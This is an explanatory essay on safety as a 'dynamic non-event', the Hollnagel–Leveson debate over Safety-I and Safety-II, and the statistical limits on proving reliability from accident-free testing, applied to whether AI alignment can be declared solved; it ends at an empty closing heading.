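# Safety as a dynamic non-event, and whether AI alignment can be declared achieved

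## What does it mean to call safety a dynamic non-event?

A dynamic non-event is an outcome in which nothing goes wrong because people keep making adjustments to prevent failures. The phrase comes from Karl Weick, an American organisational psychologist, who applied it to reliability in a 1987 article, "Organizational Culture as a Source of High Reliability". Weick was interested in workplaces such as air traffic control, where one mistake can kill hundreds of people but such mistakes hardly ever happen. Many safety researchers now apply the phrase to safety too. More recently, people who study artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to borrow from the same research. This raises a difficulty, because people often speak of "solving" AI alignment (roughly, getting an AI system to pursue what its makers want it to pursue), while Weick was describing work that nobody ever finishes.

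### The Berkeley studies

The background to Weick's article is a research project that began at the University of California, Berkeley, in the mid-1980s. Karlene Roberts, whose *Advancing Organizational Reliability* gives a first-hand history of the project, started it with Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin, and Weick, then at the University of Texas, soon joined them. They had noticed a run of disasters that seemed to come at least partly from the way organisations work, including the collapse of the Hyatt Regency hotel walkway in 1981 and the gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal in 1984. The sociologist Charles Perrow had just argued that accidents are bound to happen in technologies that are both very complex and "tightly coupled", meaning that they have little slack and a disturbance spreads through them quickly. The Berkeley group looked for organisations that had every opportunity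 to fail in this way and had not.

They chose the US Navy's Nimitz-class aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system, and the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant, owned by the Californian utility PG&E. The project began with a one-day workshop aboard the carrier USS Carl Vinson, where managers from all three organizations found that they faced much the same problems. After that, the researchers relied on long case studies, because formal interviews and questionnaires are of little use when nobody yet knows what to ask. On the carriers they found twenty different communication devices, from radios to sound-powered phones, and a "buddy system" in which one crew member watches what another does.

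Such places came to be called high reliability organisations. They run hazardous operations for long periods with far fewer serious accidents than expected. Researchers have never quite agreed on a definition, but an important criterion on Rochlin's list is that these organisations are reluctant to learn their main task by ordinary trial and error, because they fear the first error will leave no chance for another trial.

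Roberts acknowledges that the group studied only parts of larger organisations (flight operations, not the whole ship or the Navy), and that most research in the field still picks organisations because they already look reliable. Such studies can show what people in successful units do day to day, but not how many accidents those activities prevented, because the researchers had no comparison carrier whose crew had stopped doing them.

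### An uneventful flight

The Berkeley findings suggested that variation in what people do can help keep hazardous technology safe. Managers of such technology usually think of unreliability as unwanted variation, and expect the system to be safe if people do the same correct thing every time. The British psychologist James Reason did much to publicise the findings. In *Human error*, published in a medical journal, Reason (2000) wrote that high reliability organisations regard human variability, in the form of people compensating for changing events, as one of their most important safeguards. He explained Weick's phrase by saying that reliability is dynamic because people preserve it through timely adjustments, and a non-event because good outcomes rarely attract attention.

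Weick used "dynamic" to mean stability that depends on constant adjustment. A cyclist stays upright only by steering all the time, adjusting to the road as it changes, whereas a boulder at the bottom of a valley stays where it is without anyone's help. *Safety Culture*, a US Energy Department glossary that draws on Weick's later work, explains that when one part of a system changes, other parts must continuously change to compensate, or the outcome will not stay stable.

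Suppose an air traffic controller has two airliners at 35,000 feet on crossing courses. If she does nothing, they will pass about three nautical miles apart, but the rules for this airspace require at least five miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. She asks the first pilot to turn ten degrees right, which should widen the gap to seven miles. A few minutes later, the second aircraft has a stronger tailwind than forecast and the gap is shrinking towards five miles, so she asks its pilot to slow down by twenty knots. Then the first pilot wants to turn back left to avoid a storm cloud. That would undo the original turn, so she has the second aircraft descend 1,000 feet before she agrees.

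Changes in heading, speed and height have kept the two aircraft at least as far apart as the rule requires throughout. Most people will only ever know when the flights departed and arrived, and that there was no incident.

This makes reliability of Weick's sort hard to see, in two ways. First, people cannot count the mistakes they did not make. The controller does not know how many collisions she has prevented in her career, and there may have been none, since aircraft that break the five-mile rule mostly miss each other anyway. So she has only a rough idea of how reliable she is, and a rougher one of which of her habits is responsible. Second, a constant outcome gives people nothing to watch. *Achieving a safe culture* (Reason, 1998) paraphrases Weick as saying that people who see nothing presume that nothing is happening, and that nothing will go on happening if they carry on as before.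 A quiet night on which no two courses ever crossed would have left the same record as the controller's busy one, so someone using only the record to decide how many controllers to employ could not tell the two nights apart.

Weick later told Coutu (2003), in the interview *Sense and Reliability*, that operators in a nuclear control room make "judgments and adjustments and comparisons" to keep the day dull, rather than just watching their dials. Once an operator finds the job boring, they may stop making these small corrections.

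### Reliability or safety?

Sources differ on the phrase's wording and date. In 1998 Reason wrote that Weick had described *safety* as a dynamic non-event, and dated the remark to 1991. Two years later Reason quoted it as a remark about *reliability* and cited the 1987 article, as does Reason's later chapter *Individual and Collective Mindfulness*. The 1987 article is the earlier source, and reliability was the original noun. But the safety version is not simply a misquotation, because the Energy Department's glossary uses it to define safety and credits it to *Managing the Unexpected*, Weick's own 2001 book with Kathleen Sutcliffe.

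Replacing "reliability" with "safety" is harmless on a flight deck, where a reliable landing is also a safe one. Elsewhere the two can differ. A reactor that shut itself down at every doubtful reading might be very safe, but it would be a very unreliable source of electricity. In 2000, Reason moved from one to the other within two sentences, quoting Weick on reliability and then explaining how *safety* is preserved. The idea still holds, since either outcome may depend on constant correction, but a claim about one is not automatically a claim about the other.

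### Five habits

If the outcome depends on people continuing to adjust, the obvious thing to ask is what keeps them doing it. Weick, Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld gave an answer in 1999. The Field Guide's *Organizing for High Reliability*, a summary of their paper, lists five processes that together make up what they called collective mindfulness:

- preoccupation with failure, which means treating any lapse or near miss as news about the health of the whole system;
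- reluctance to simplify, or keeping several interpretations of events in play;
- sensitivity to operations, a shared and current picture of what is happening at the front line;
- commitment to resilience, the capacity to contain surprises that foresight missed;
- deference to expertise, so that decisions move to whoever knows most, whatever their rank. (The 1999 paper had the less friendly name "underspecification of structures".)

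The habits are easiest to recognise where they are missing. *Managing the Unexpected* (Weick and Sutcliffe, 2007) describes the Cerro Grande fire of May 2000, which began as a planned burn of 300 acres in New Mexico and ended by consuming 48,000 acres and 235 homes. The man in charge had rated the difficulty of the burn on the wrong scale, which had been posted online by mistake. The right scale would have put the fire closer to a level he was not qualified to direct. Nobody redid the ratings on the day. On the first night the crew could not put out the inner edge of their own boundary strip, which suggested the fire was more active than the plan assumed. Around midnight the man in charge sent ten firefighters who seemed exhausted back down the mountain, along with five others, leaving six to hold the fire. At three in the morning he asked for twenty fresh firefighters, and the dispatcher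 replied that the request would have to wait for a supervisor who came in at seven. This account benefits from hindsight, since plenty of planned burns must have had a tired crew and an unhelpful dispatcher and still ended safely. The case therefore illustrates the habits better than it proves that they work.

*Individual and Collective Mindfulness* describes a case with the opposite outcome. During heart surgery on a baby, a scrub nurse's count showed that a swab was missing. The surgeon ignored her repeated warnings and carried on. After ten minutes she announced that she would hand over no more instruments, so the surgeon had to look. The team recovered the swab, which had been pressing on a coronary artery. Her refusal forced the surgeon to defer to her expertise and turned a likely crisis into a non-event.

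An organisation can never finish any of the five. According to *Organizing for Reliable Work*, a summary adapted from the 2001 book, people at Diablo Canyon remind themselves that they have neither experienced nor deduced every way the plant could fail. Weick was therefore unhappy when "high reliability organisation" became a marketing label. In a passage that Roberts quotes, he complained that the label implied an organisation which has achieved "the honor of being an HRO" can move on to other things.

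### From control rooms to AI models

The same worry arises about AI, and explaining it requires a few terms. A *model* is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers, its *weights*. In *training*, an automatic procedure changes the weights a little at a time so that the model's outputs score better on some measure the developers have chosen. When training stops and the weights no longer change, the model is a *frozen model*. It computes one fixed function, so the same input always produces the same output or, if the program picks its words partly at random, the same odds for each possible output. *Deployment* is putting the model to work, usually with software tools attached and with users the developers have never met.

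*Alignment* is the degree to which an AI system's aims and behaviour match a stated target, such as the developer's intentions or a written set of principles. Leaving the target unstated causes a lot of confusion, because a system can match one target closely and another badly. Two people may then disagree about whether the system is aligned even though they agree about everything it does.

It also matters whether safety is a property of the model or of the whole system it is part of. A *model-level property* is true of a frozen model by itself, whoever uses it and wherever it runs, such as giving a certain answer to a certain input. A *system-level property* is true of the model together with its tools, users, overseers and surroundings. *Individual and Collective Mindfulness* describes a hospital death that shows the difference, though no AI was involved. A junior doctor injected a cancer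 drug into a young man's spine when it should have gone into a vein. The syringe carried a warning, and the supervising doctor read out the patient's name, the drug and the dose, but not the route. Inspecting the syringe would not have revealed that the hospital was unsafe that afternoon.

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) applies this to AI by drawing on the work of Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer who has long argued that reliability and safety are different. Reliability can be a property of a component, so it makes sense to measure it on a model. Safety belongs to the larger system in which the model operates, and neither property guarantees the other. An AI model that forecasts the weather for airlines may sometimes be wrong without endangering anyone, provided the rest of the aviation system stops a bad forecast from becoming a hazard.

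Others have drawn the link to Weick's field directly. In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, Dietterich (2018) points out that every AI system has a human organisation around it, and he wants the people and the AI in high-risk uses to work together as a high reliability organisation. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) cites the Berkeley research to suggest, more hopefully, that strong safety can sometimes coexist with unreliable technical parts, so long as an organisation knows their limits and actively manages them. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a code of conduct for the researchers themselves, with public audits and red-team exercises (organised attempts to make a system misbehave), and likens its norms to three of the habits: preoccupation with failure, reluctance to simplify and commitment to resilience. All three papers assume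 that somebody will have to keep paying attention after the model is built, but they leave open how much work on the model alone could settle beforehand.

A frozen model is a mathematical object, and some statements about mathematical objects stay true once proved. "Alignment is solved" might be such a statement. Or it might be closer to the controller's report that her two aircraft are safely apart, which is true when she makes it and stays true only while somebody works to keep them apart. In that case, announcing that alignment is solved may be a category error, a mistake about what kind of thing alignment is. The question is which comparison fits, or which parts of alignment each one fits, and what a developer or a government could then properly declare.

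## Why did Hollnagel say that safety is something a system does, and who disagrees?

Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher, says safety is something a system does because he thinks designers can never build in enough of it beforehand. Staff in a hospital or an air traffic control centre keep meeting situations nobody planned for. They adjust their work to fit, and on most days nobody comes to harm. This idea is close to Weick's dynamic non-event, but Weick was describing a few unusually reliable organisations, whereas Hollnagel means most of the large systems people work in today.

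Hollnagel (2008) wrote in *From protection to resilience*, a paper for aviation psychologists, that "safety is something a system does, rather than something a system has". He credited the idea to *resilience engineering*, a school of safety research from the mid-2000s that studies how systems keep working by adapting to expected and unexpected conditions. He cited a 2006 book that he had edited with David Woods and Nancy Leveson, who has since become his harshest critic.

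### Systems that nobody can fully describe

By *safety by design*, Hollnagel means taking every practicable precaution ahead of time, while engineers are conceiving a system, planning its operation or getting it ready for use. For machinery he regards this as a requirement. But designers can only take precautions against what they can predict, and for that they need a good description of the system. He calls a system *tractable* if it meets four conditions:

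- people know the principles by which it works;
- a description of it does not need too many details;
- they can produce the description fairly quickly;
- the system does not change while they are describing it.

Hollnagel considers the last condition the most important and, in a way, a synthesis of the others. If people only half understand the principles and there are a great many details, describing the system takes so long that it changes before they finish. In slides for a health-care audience, Hollnagel (2017) mentions that emergency surgery on a broken hip involves about 75 clinical guidelines and policies. Anyone who tried to write down how they all apply on one ward would probably find that some had changed in the meantime. A frozen AI model, by contrast, meets the last condition, whether or not it meets the other three.

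An *intractable* system is therefore *underspecified*, meaning that nobody can write instructions precise enough for every situation. Staff have to adapt their instructions to conditions the writers did not expect. Because time and resources are limited, these adjustments are approximate, but they are usually good enough.

In PSNet's *In Conversation With… Erik Hollnagel, PhD* (2019), an interview for an American patient-safety website, Hollnagel described some Australian nurses who were supposed to take their computers and equipment everywhere on trolleys. They could not take the trolleys into the rooms of patients in sterile conditions, so they had to find workarounds. Suppose one nurse reads the dose off the screen in the corridor and remembers it until she reaches the bed. She does this hundreds of times without a mistake. Then one night a colleague stops her at the door to ask about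 another patient, and she gives the wrong dose. An investigator would correctly find that she had relied on her memory, but she had also relied on it every time she gave the right dose.

This is why Hollnagel thinks success and failure come from the same source. In an intractable system, he says, most accidents result from unexpected combinations of ordinary variation in how people work, rather than from a broken part. Managers who eliminate this variation will also eliminate the adjustments that keep the system running. He wants them to monitor the variation continuously, damping it where it threatens to get out of control and encouraging it where it helps.

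He sets out the contrast as two "idealised positions" on why systems are safe and efficient, which he calls Theory W and Theory Z.

| | Theory W | Theory Z |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers design the system well, and staff maintain it scrupulously | People learn to get round design flaws and glitches |
| Procedures | The procedures are complete and correct | People interpret procedures to suit actual conditions |
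| Operators | Operators behave as their trainers taught them to | People adjust what they do to the demands of the situation |
| Surprises | Designers foresee every contingency | People notice when something goes wrong and can often correct it |

Someone who believes Theory W treats human variation as a threat and responds with barriers, rules and automation. Hollnagel thinks this approach was reasonable enough when engineers developed the standard methods, between about 1965 and 1985, but that many systems have since become too complex for it.

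In the 2008 paper, Hollnagel argues that safety by design must be "complemented by" *safety by management*, which means controlling work as it happens. An organisation needs four abilities to do this. It has to *respond* to trouble by adapting its prepared responses to what is actually happening. It has to *monitor* events and its own performance, and check now and then that it is still watching the right things. It has to *anticipate* more distant disruptions and pressures. It also has to *learn* from experience, which is hard because somebody must decide which experiences count and what to change because of them.

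The 2017 slides turn the abilities into questions an organisation can ask itself: which events it has a response ready for, how long it takes to interpret a measurement, how far ahead it looks, and whether it learns all the time or only after something has happened. A hospital department could have good answers in March and poor ones in November, after a few resignations, even if its equipment and written procedures hadn't changed.

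### Counting what goes right

Hollnagel later gave the two outlooks the names most people now use. Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015), in *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, define *Safety-I* as a state in which as few things as possible go wrong. Under *Safety-II*, the aim is for as many things as possible to go right. They complain that Safety-I leads people to study only the rare failures. If something goes wrong once in 10,000 times, the other 9,999 cases get little attention, though they could show how people usually make things go right. They also point out that a perfectly safe hospital would have no adverse outcomes to count, so its managers would struggle to show that their safety budget achieved anything.

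The same worry led Hollnagel to correct Weick. If safety is a non-event, the 2017 slides object, then nobody can observe it or measure it. He proposes to call it a "dynamic event" instead, the event being an acceptable outcome, such as a patient who gets the right treatment. He writes the possible views of safety as sums, each running over outcomes numbered from 1 to n:

- the accident count: safety = Σ accidentᵢ (so that a lower total is better);
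- the non-accident count, for Weick's phrase: safety = Σ not-accidentᵢ;
- the success count, which he prefers: safety = Σ acceptable outcomeᵢ.

Hollnagel says that the more acceptable outcomes there are, the safer the system is. Taken literally, this cannot be right. Suppose one ferry company makes a million good crossings and one on which the ship sinks and everyone aboard drowns, while a smaller company makes half a million crossings and loses nobody. Judged by the success count, the first company is twice as safe as the second.

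Dividing by the number of crossings removes the advantage of size. The big company now scores 99.9999 per cent and the small one 100 per cent, which ranks them correctly. But the score doesn't measure how bad an outcome is, so the big company would have scored the same if its one bad crossing had only arrived too late for the last train.

One could weight the outcomes, and another of Hollnagel's slides plots outcomes on a scale from negative to positive. Suppose each good crossing is worth +1 and the sinking is worth −w. The total is then 1,000,000 − w, which is negative only if w is more than a million. To choose w, somebody has to decide how bad a sinking is, and so has to think about what goes wrong, which Safety-II was supposed to stop people from dwelling on.

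The success count may not even contain much new information. If every crossing is either acceptable or an accident, the number of successes is n minus the number of accidents. The success count adds information only when some crossings are neither. If the captain turns back because of fog, there is no accident, but the passengers have not got where they were going. The success count therefore adds a record of whether the ferry does its job, which is well worth knowing but is closer to reliability than to safety.

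Perhaps the sum is best read as advice about where to look. Hollnagel also says in the slides that a proper measure of safety has to start from an understanding of how everyday work goes right, which suggests that he did not think he had finished developing one. The missing element seems to be risk, which engineers usually define as some combination of the likelihood and severity of a loss. Aven (2022) says in *A risk science perspective on the discussion concerning Safety I, Safety II* that the literature on these approaches deals with risk only to a limited degree.

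### Leveson's defence of design

Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, rejects nearly all of this and says Safety-I does not exist as Hollnagel describes it. She says that in forty years of safety engineering she has never met an engineer who believed designers can foresee everything, and that engineers have a stock phrase, "unknown unknowns", for what they miss. Anyone who did believe it, she argues, would put the risk at zero and have no reason to carry out a risk assessment. She also says engineers have been designing safety in from the start for at least a century, and with more urgency since the Second World War, rather than mostly waiting for accidents and then investigating them. Her objection is probably stronger because the 2015 white paper lists STAMP, her own model of how accidents happen, as an example of Safety-I thinking.

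For Leveson, safety is freedom from losses that the system's stakeholders have agreed are unacceptable. A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to such a loss. Engineers try to eliminate each hazard from the design. If they cannot, they try to make it rarer, then to stop it from turning into an accident, and as a last resort to limit the damage. For example, if a plant is in danger whenever a maintenance worker leaves a certain valve open, engineers can redesign the plant so that an open valve does no harm, without studying all of everyday maintenance.

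This also gives her an answer to the measurement problem. She agrees that it is hard to persuade people to pay for safety when nothing happens. But she argues that the case for a system should rest on how its design controls each hazard, which counting accidents cannot show. For example, nobody would call one accidental nuclear explosion "safer" than two.

Her sharper complaint is that Hollnagel never defines "goes right". He obviously does not think it matters more that passengers enjoy a flight than that the plane does not crash. But to say whether a flight went right as regards safety, one must first say which losses it was supposed to avoid, and that means defining what it is for a flight to go wrong. The example of the ferry companies supports her argument.

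Leveson's charge that Safety-I is a straw man is only partly fair. Hollnagel called the position "idealised" in 2008, and an idealised position does not need actual believers. But in a passage from his 2014 book that Leveson quotes, he attributed much the same assumptions to the "usual practice" of accident analysis and risk assessment, so she is entitled to ask whose practice he meant. It may partly be that of hospitals. Leveson says that health care has concentrated on investigating incidents after the fact, with techniques that are "not very sophisticated". Writing from inside that field, Lawton (2018) objects more mildly in *It Ain't What You Do (But the Way That You Do It)* that people who manage patient safety in the name of Safety-I do not always follow the systems thinking behind it, but that this is no reason to dismiss Safety-I. On this account, something like Hollnagel's Safety-I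 exists as bad practice, though nobody holds it as a considered theory.

Hollnagel and Leveson disagree more fundamentally about intractability. In the same 2014 book, Hollnagel gives financial markets and emergency management after a natural disaster as examples of intractable systems. Leveson replies that governments plan for emergencies long in advance, or there would be no supplies, radios or trained crews when disaster came. She also argues that people understand how engineered systems work because people designed them. If the engineers who built a dangerous system could not understand it, she says, she would certainly not ask an operator to fix it in real time.

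Hollnagel has a reasonable defence, because he applies underspecification only to the human and organisational parts of a system and accepts that the technical parts need a complete specification. An emergency plan can provide the radios, but it cannot specify which of two collapsed houses a crew should search first. Leveson herself concedes that modern systems have too many possible states for engineers to test them all before use, so unanticipated things happen once the system is running. If so, something has to deal with them, and the open question is how heavily a designer should rely on people to do that.

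### Reliable parts and adaptable people

Leveson's answer depends partly on her distinction between reliability and safety. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) defines reliability as the probability that a component does what its specification requires, over time and under given conditions.

Their example of reliable parts in an unsafe system is NASA's Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft unfolded its landing legs during its descent to Mars, the movement produced stray signals, which the engineers had expected. The onboard software interpreted these signals as a landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines. The lander fell the rest of the way. The legs, the software and the engines had all worked as specified, but the designers had not considered how the legs and the software would interact.

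Hollnagel could accept all of this, since he also thinks accidents can happen without anything breaking. But the lander is a difficult case for him because nobody was on board to notice the mistake and adjust. Only the designers could have prevented the crash, and they would have had to do it before the launch.

Leveson and colleagues argue that even when people are on the spot, they may not know enough to adjust safely. The lowest-ranking sailor on an aircraft carrier may call off a landing, and this works because there is so little other traffic that calling it off is almost always safe. It may be unsafe at a busy airport, where pilots have broken off a landing and come too close to another aircraft taking off on a crossing runway. Such a pilot has made a sensible correction that reduces one hazard but increases another, and cannot tell this from the cockpit. Fixing the problem is up to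 whoever plans the runways and procedures.

Sometimes operators know what to do but have no means of doing it. Leveson describes an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in a storm. The crew tried to slow it with reverse thrust, but the software had classified the aircraft as still in the air, where reverse thrust is dangerous, and blocked the command. The plane crashed into a mound at the end of the runway. At the Fukushima nuclear plant, the tsunami flooded the basement that housed the electrical supply the operators needed. Leveson concludes from cases like these that operators need a way to find out about a hazard in time, accurate information about the state of the system, and some action that will get them out of trouble. Engineers have to provide for all three in advance.

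This seems right, and it implies that human adaptability is partly a product of design. It also fits Hollnagel's 2008 view that management should complement design, and the 2015 white paper in which he and his colleagues proposed combining the two outlooks and keeping many of the existing methods. But in a 2018 book that Leveson quotes, Hollnagel says that efforts to prevent things from going wrong should be "replaced by" efforts to ensure that everything goes well. Leveson has good reason to call this dangerous. On a ship, it would mean giving up lifeboat drills to concentrate on smooth crossings.

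### Does Safety-II make anyone safer?

In *The Emperor has no clothes*, Cooper (2020) groups Safety-II with two related movements as the "New View" and reports that no peer-reviewed study had shown the New View to improve safety performance. He relies on two literature surveys. One covered 472 works on resilience engineering and, by his account, reported none that demonstrated an effect on safety. The other covered 46 works on safety management and found that quantitative studies of whether resilience engineering is useful for managing safety were "entirely missing". Cooper adds that New View advocates mostly borrow their practical tools from Safety-I. If injuries fell at a company that had adopted their ideas, nobody could tell whether the ideas or the old tools had caused the drop.

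In 2019, PSNet's interviewer put a similar question to Hollnagel, asking for a case in health care where the approach had led to a real improvement. He gave the example of the nurses and their trolleys, which shows how staff cope but not that fewer patients came to harm. He also described a Swedish project in which staff met briefly every day to talk about their work. He said the benefit would not be measurable in two weeks or two months but would come, and he was sure that patients would be healthier for it. He may be right, but he gave no date or number, so it is hard to see what would prove him wrong.

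Some of Cooper's other arguments are weaker. He warns that an organisation that looks only at the 99.9 per cent of cases that succeed still has one failure in a thousand. At that rate, 125,000 of America's 125 million workers could have died at work in 2019. The actual number was 5,333, which can equally be stated as a survival rate of 99.996 per cent. The example shows that 99.9 per cent would be a terrible target, but it doesn't show that counting successes is a mistake.

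Cooper also uses deep-sea fishing to compare the two philosophies. Skippers who answer to nobody keep fishing in worse and worse conditions, which he calls "pure" resilience engineering, and the rate of fatal incidents is half as high where the industry has formal safety structures. This is a good argument for such structures but a poor test of Hollnagel's approach, because he asks organisations to monitor, anticipate and learn, and a skipper who ignores the weather is hardly doing that.

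Cooper's main finding still stands, and it should embarrass anyone selling Safety-II as a way to cut accidents. But it does not count against the more modest idea that safety takes continuing work. Cooper's own preferred methods include incident reporting, audits, and having workers observe one another's behaviour, all of which work only as long as people keep doing them.

### A state that somebody maintains

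Hollnagel and Woods wrote in 2006, as quoted by Cooper, that safety "is not a system property". Leveson and colleagues write that it is one, but the two groups are denying different things. Leveson and colleagues mean that safety belongs to the whole system and cannot be found by inspecting a single component. Hollnagel and Woods mean that a system cannot acquire safety once and then keep it without effort. Safety could easily be a property of the whole system that lasts only as long as the system keeps working to maintain it.

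Hollnagel's 2008 paper quotes a definition that matches this almost exactly. It comes from a 2006 manual by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, which defines safety as a state in which the risk of harm has been reduced to an acceptable level and stays there "through a continuing process" of finding hazards and managing risks. Hollnagel cites it as an example of the established view because it defines safety by the absence of something, but it is also compatible with his own view. An airline can be in a safe state today, but that state depends on a process, so the airline may no longer be safe next year if it has laid off the people who were looking for hazards.

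A heated house in winter is similar. It has a temperature that anyone can read off a thermometer, and it stays at that temperature because a boiler keeps running. Leveson remarks that Hollnagel's "approximate adjustments" sound like ordinary feedback control, in which a controller, such as a thermostat, compares the current state with the desired one and corrects the difference. The insulation, which the builders put in before anyone moved in, affects how hard the boiler has to work and how long the house stays warm if the boiler breaks down. Better design can likewise reduce how much people have to adjust later and give them more time to recover from mistakes.

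ICAO's definition also requires someone to decide what level of risk is acceptable. Leveson distrusts such definitions because the people who profit from a system and the people it may injure are likely to disagree about that level. She observes that few people would call their bank account secure if thieves broke into it only twice a month. She prefers to define safety absolutely, as freedom from the losses in question, and then ask how close a system comes to it. A system can meet ICAO's definition without meeting hers, so two people who agree about all the risks may still disagree about whether it is safe.

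Hollnagel, meanwhile, has moved further away from the noun "safety". The title of his latest book, *From Safety to Safely* (Hollnagel, 2026), replaces it with an adverb, much as *Resilience is a Verb* (Woods, 2018) had recast resilience as a verb. "Safely" describes how people carry out an activity, so it can apply to running a hospital only while people are running it.

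## What can a long run without accidents prove?

The political scientist Paul Schulman wrote that reliability is "not bankable", a remark Weick and Sutcliffe quote at the start of *Sustaining Sustained Performance*, a chapter in the third edition of *Managing the Unexpected*. He meant that an organisation cannot save up past successes and use them later. This is right as a description of the work, because an air traffic controller who kept every aircraft apart last night still has to do it again tonight.

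A long run without accidents can show that accidents are uncommon, but it can seldom show that they are rare enough for a system that millions of people use every day, or for one where a single accident could kill hundreds.

### The rule of three

Suppose a developer asks a chatbot 10,000 medical questions and it never gives dangerous advice. Let p be the chance that any one answer is dangerous, and assume each question is an independent trial. The chance of n safe answers in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ.

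If p were 1 in 1,000, the chance of 10,000 safe answers would be about 1 in 22,000, so the developer can be confident that the chatbot is better than that. If p were 1 in 100,000, the chance would be about 90 per cent, so the test gives almost no reason to reject that rate. Statisticians often draw the line at 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*. If the true rate were higher than that, n trials in a row without a failure would happen less than one time in twenty.

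If a chatbot gives no dangerous answers in 10,000 test questions, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is still 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a billion similar questions a day could produce 300,000 dangerous answers daily. For this reason, Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that making individual failures rare is not enough in practice, though he accepts that many uses of AI do not need perfection.

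To show that the rate is below one in a billion, the developer would need about three billion trials without a failure. A single failure would raise the number to about 4.7 billion. At one question a second, three billion questions would take 95 years, although a thousand copies of the chatbot could finish them in five weeks.

### Starting from ignorance

The rule of three gives a limit on the failure rate, but people usually want to know how likely the next stretch is to be clean. A Bayesian calculation can answer this, provided one first says how plausible each failure rate seemed before the test. Someone who knows nothing might use a *uniform prior*, which treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The chance of n clean trials, averaged over all those values, is

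∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1)

and the chance of 2n clean trials is 1/(2n + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next n trials will be clean, given that the first n were:

(n + 1)/(2n + 1)

After 10,000 safe answers, there is about an even chance that the next 10,000 will include a dangerous one.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) show in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that an observer with no prior knowledge must watch a program run for a billion hours without failing to have even odds that it will run for another billion hours without failing.

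The uniform prior is arguably much too pessimistic, because it gives the chatbot a 50 per cent chance of being dangerous more often than not, and nobody would bother to test a chatbot that bad. Littlewood and Strigini concede that people may disagree about how to represent ignorance, but they point out that these disagreements cannot account for a gap of several orders of magnitude.

### Aircraft software and driverless cars

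Regulators required the critical systems of civil aircraft to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have roughly a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in any given system, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli worked out how long it would take to test for something similar. They considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. On average, it would run for ten billion hours, or more than 1.1 million years, before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the expected wait for the first failure to 114 years.

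Engineers get round this problem in hardware by installing spares. The software equivalent is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority answer. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion. Testers can measure a failure rate of one in a million, so nobody has to test for a trillion runs.

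But the failures are not independent. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are hard, and different programmers get the same ones wrong. Butler and Finelli add that testing cannot establish independence either. In one of their examples, a hundred years of tests would most likely show no shared failure, even though shared failures were a thousand times more common than the engineers assumed.

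Both papers conclude that testing cannot establish reliability at this level before a system enters service. Littlewood and Strigini add that even if engineers built software that good, nobody would know until it had been in use for a very long time.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars did no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars running day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent would require 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same cars 400 years.

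By 2015 Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles without a death. By the rule of three, that record was compatible with a death rate more than 200 times that of human drivers. Human drivers cause about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do. A test fleet can therefore show fairly soon whether its cars injure people unusually often, but showing the same for deaths takes much longer.

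### What prior knowledge can add

Nobody really starts from ignorance. In the simplest version of Littlewood and Strigini's formula, prior knowledge works like extra hours of clean running. If the observer's earlier knowledge is worth b hours and the program then runs for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it runs for a further t hours is

(b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t)

Suppose b is a million hours and the test lasts a thousand. Before the test, the observer has even odds of seeing a million hours without failure. After it, the observer has even odds of seeing 1,001,000 hours. Almost all of the observer's confidence preceded the test, so the observer needs a good reason for that earlier confidence.

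A maker's track record is only weak evidence that its next product will meet the required standard. If a company's first ten products all met the standard, and one starts with a uniform prior on its success rate, the eleventh still has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short. This assumes the eleventh product is like the others, and nobody has a good way to measure how alike two pieces of software are. A formal proof could in principle provide much stronger evidence, but Littlewood and Strigini warn that it covers a description of the system and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones.

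Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject nearly twenty years later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They say that their basic message still holds but that they never set a fixed numerical limit, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence. They also recommend asking how likely it is that a program contains no relevant fault. The answer can greatly affect how much a run without accidents proves.

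Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a program is faultless, and a 50 per cent chance that it has a fault of some known frequency. After 10,000 clean trials, Bayes' rule gives these results:

| If there is a fault, the program fails once in | Chance of 10,000 clean trials despite the fault | Chance that the program is faultless, after the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 trials | 0.005% | 99.995% |
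| 10,000 trials | 37% | 73% |
| 100,000 trials | 90% | 52.5% |
| 1,000,000 trials | 99% | 50.2% |

A test without accidents is strong evidence against a fault that shows up often, but almost no evidence against one that shows up once in a million trials. For a small program with one job, an engineer might have grounds for putting the chance that it has no faults at 50%. It is hard to see what would justify the same estimate for a general chatbot, which would have to give no dangerous answer to any question anyone could ask.

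### What the arithmetic assumes

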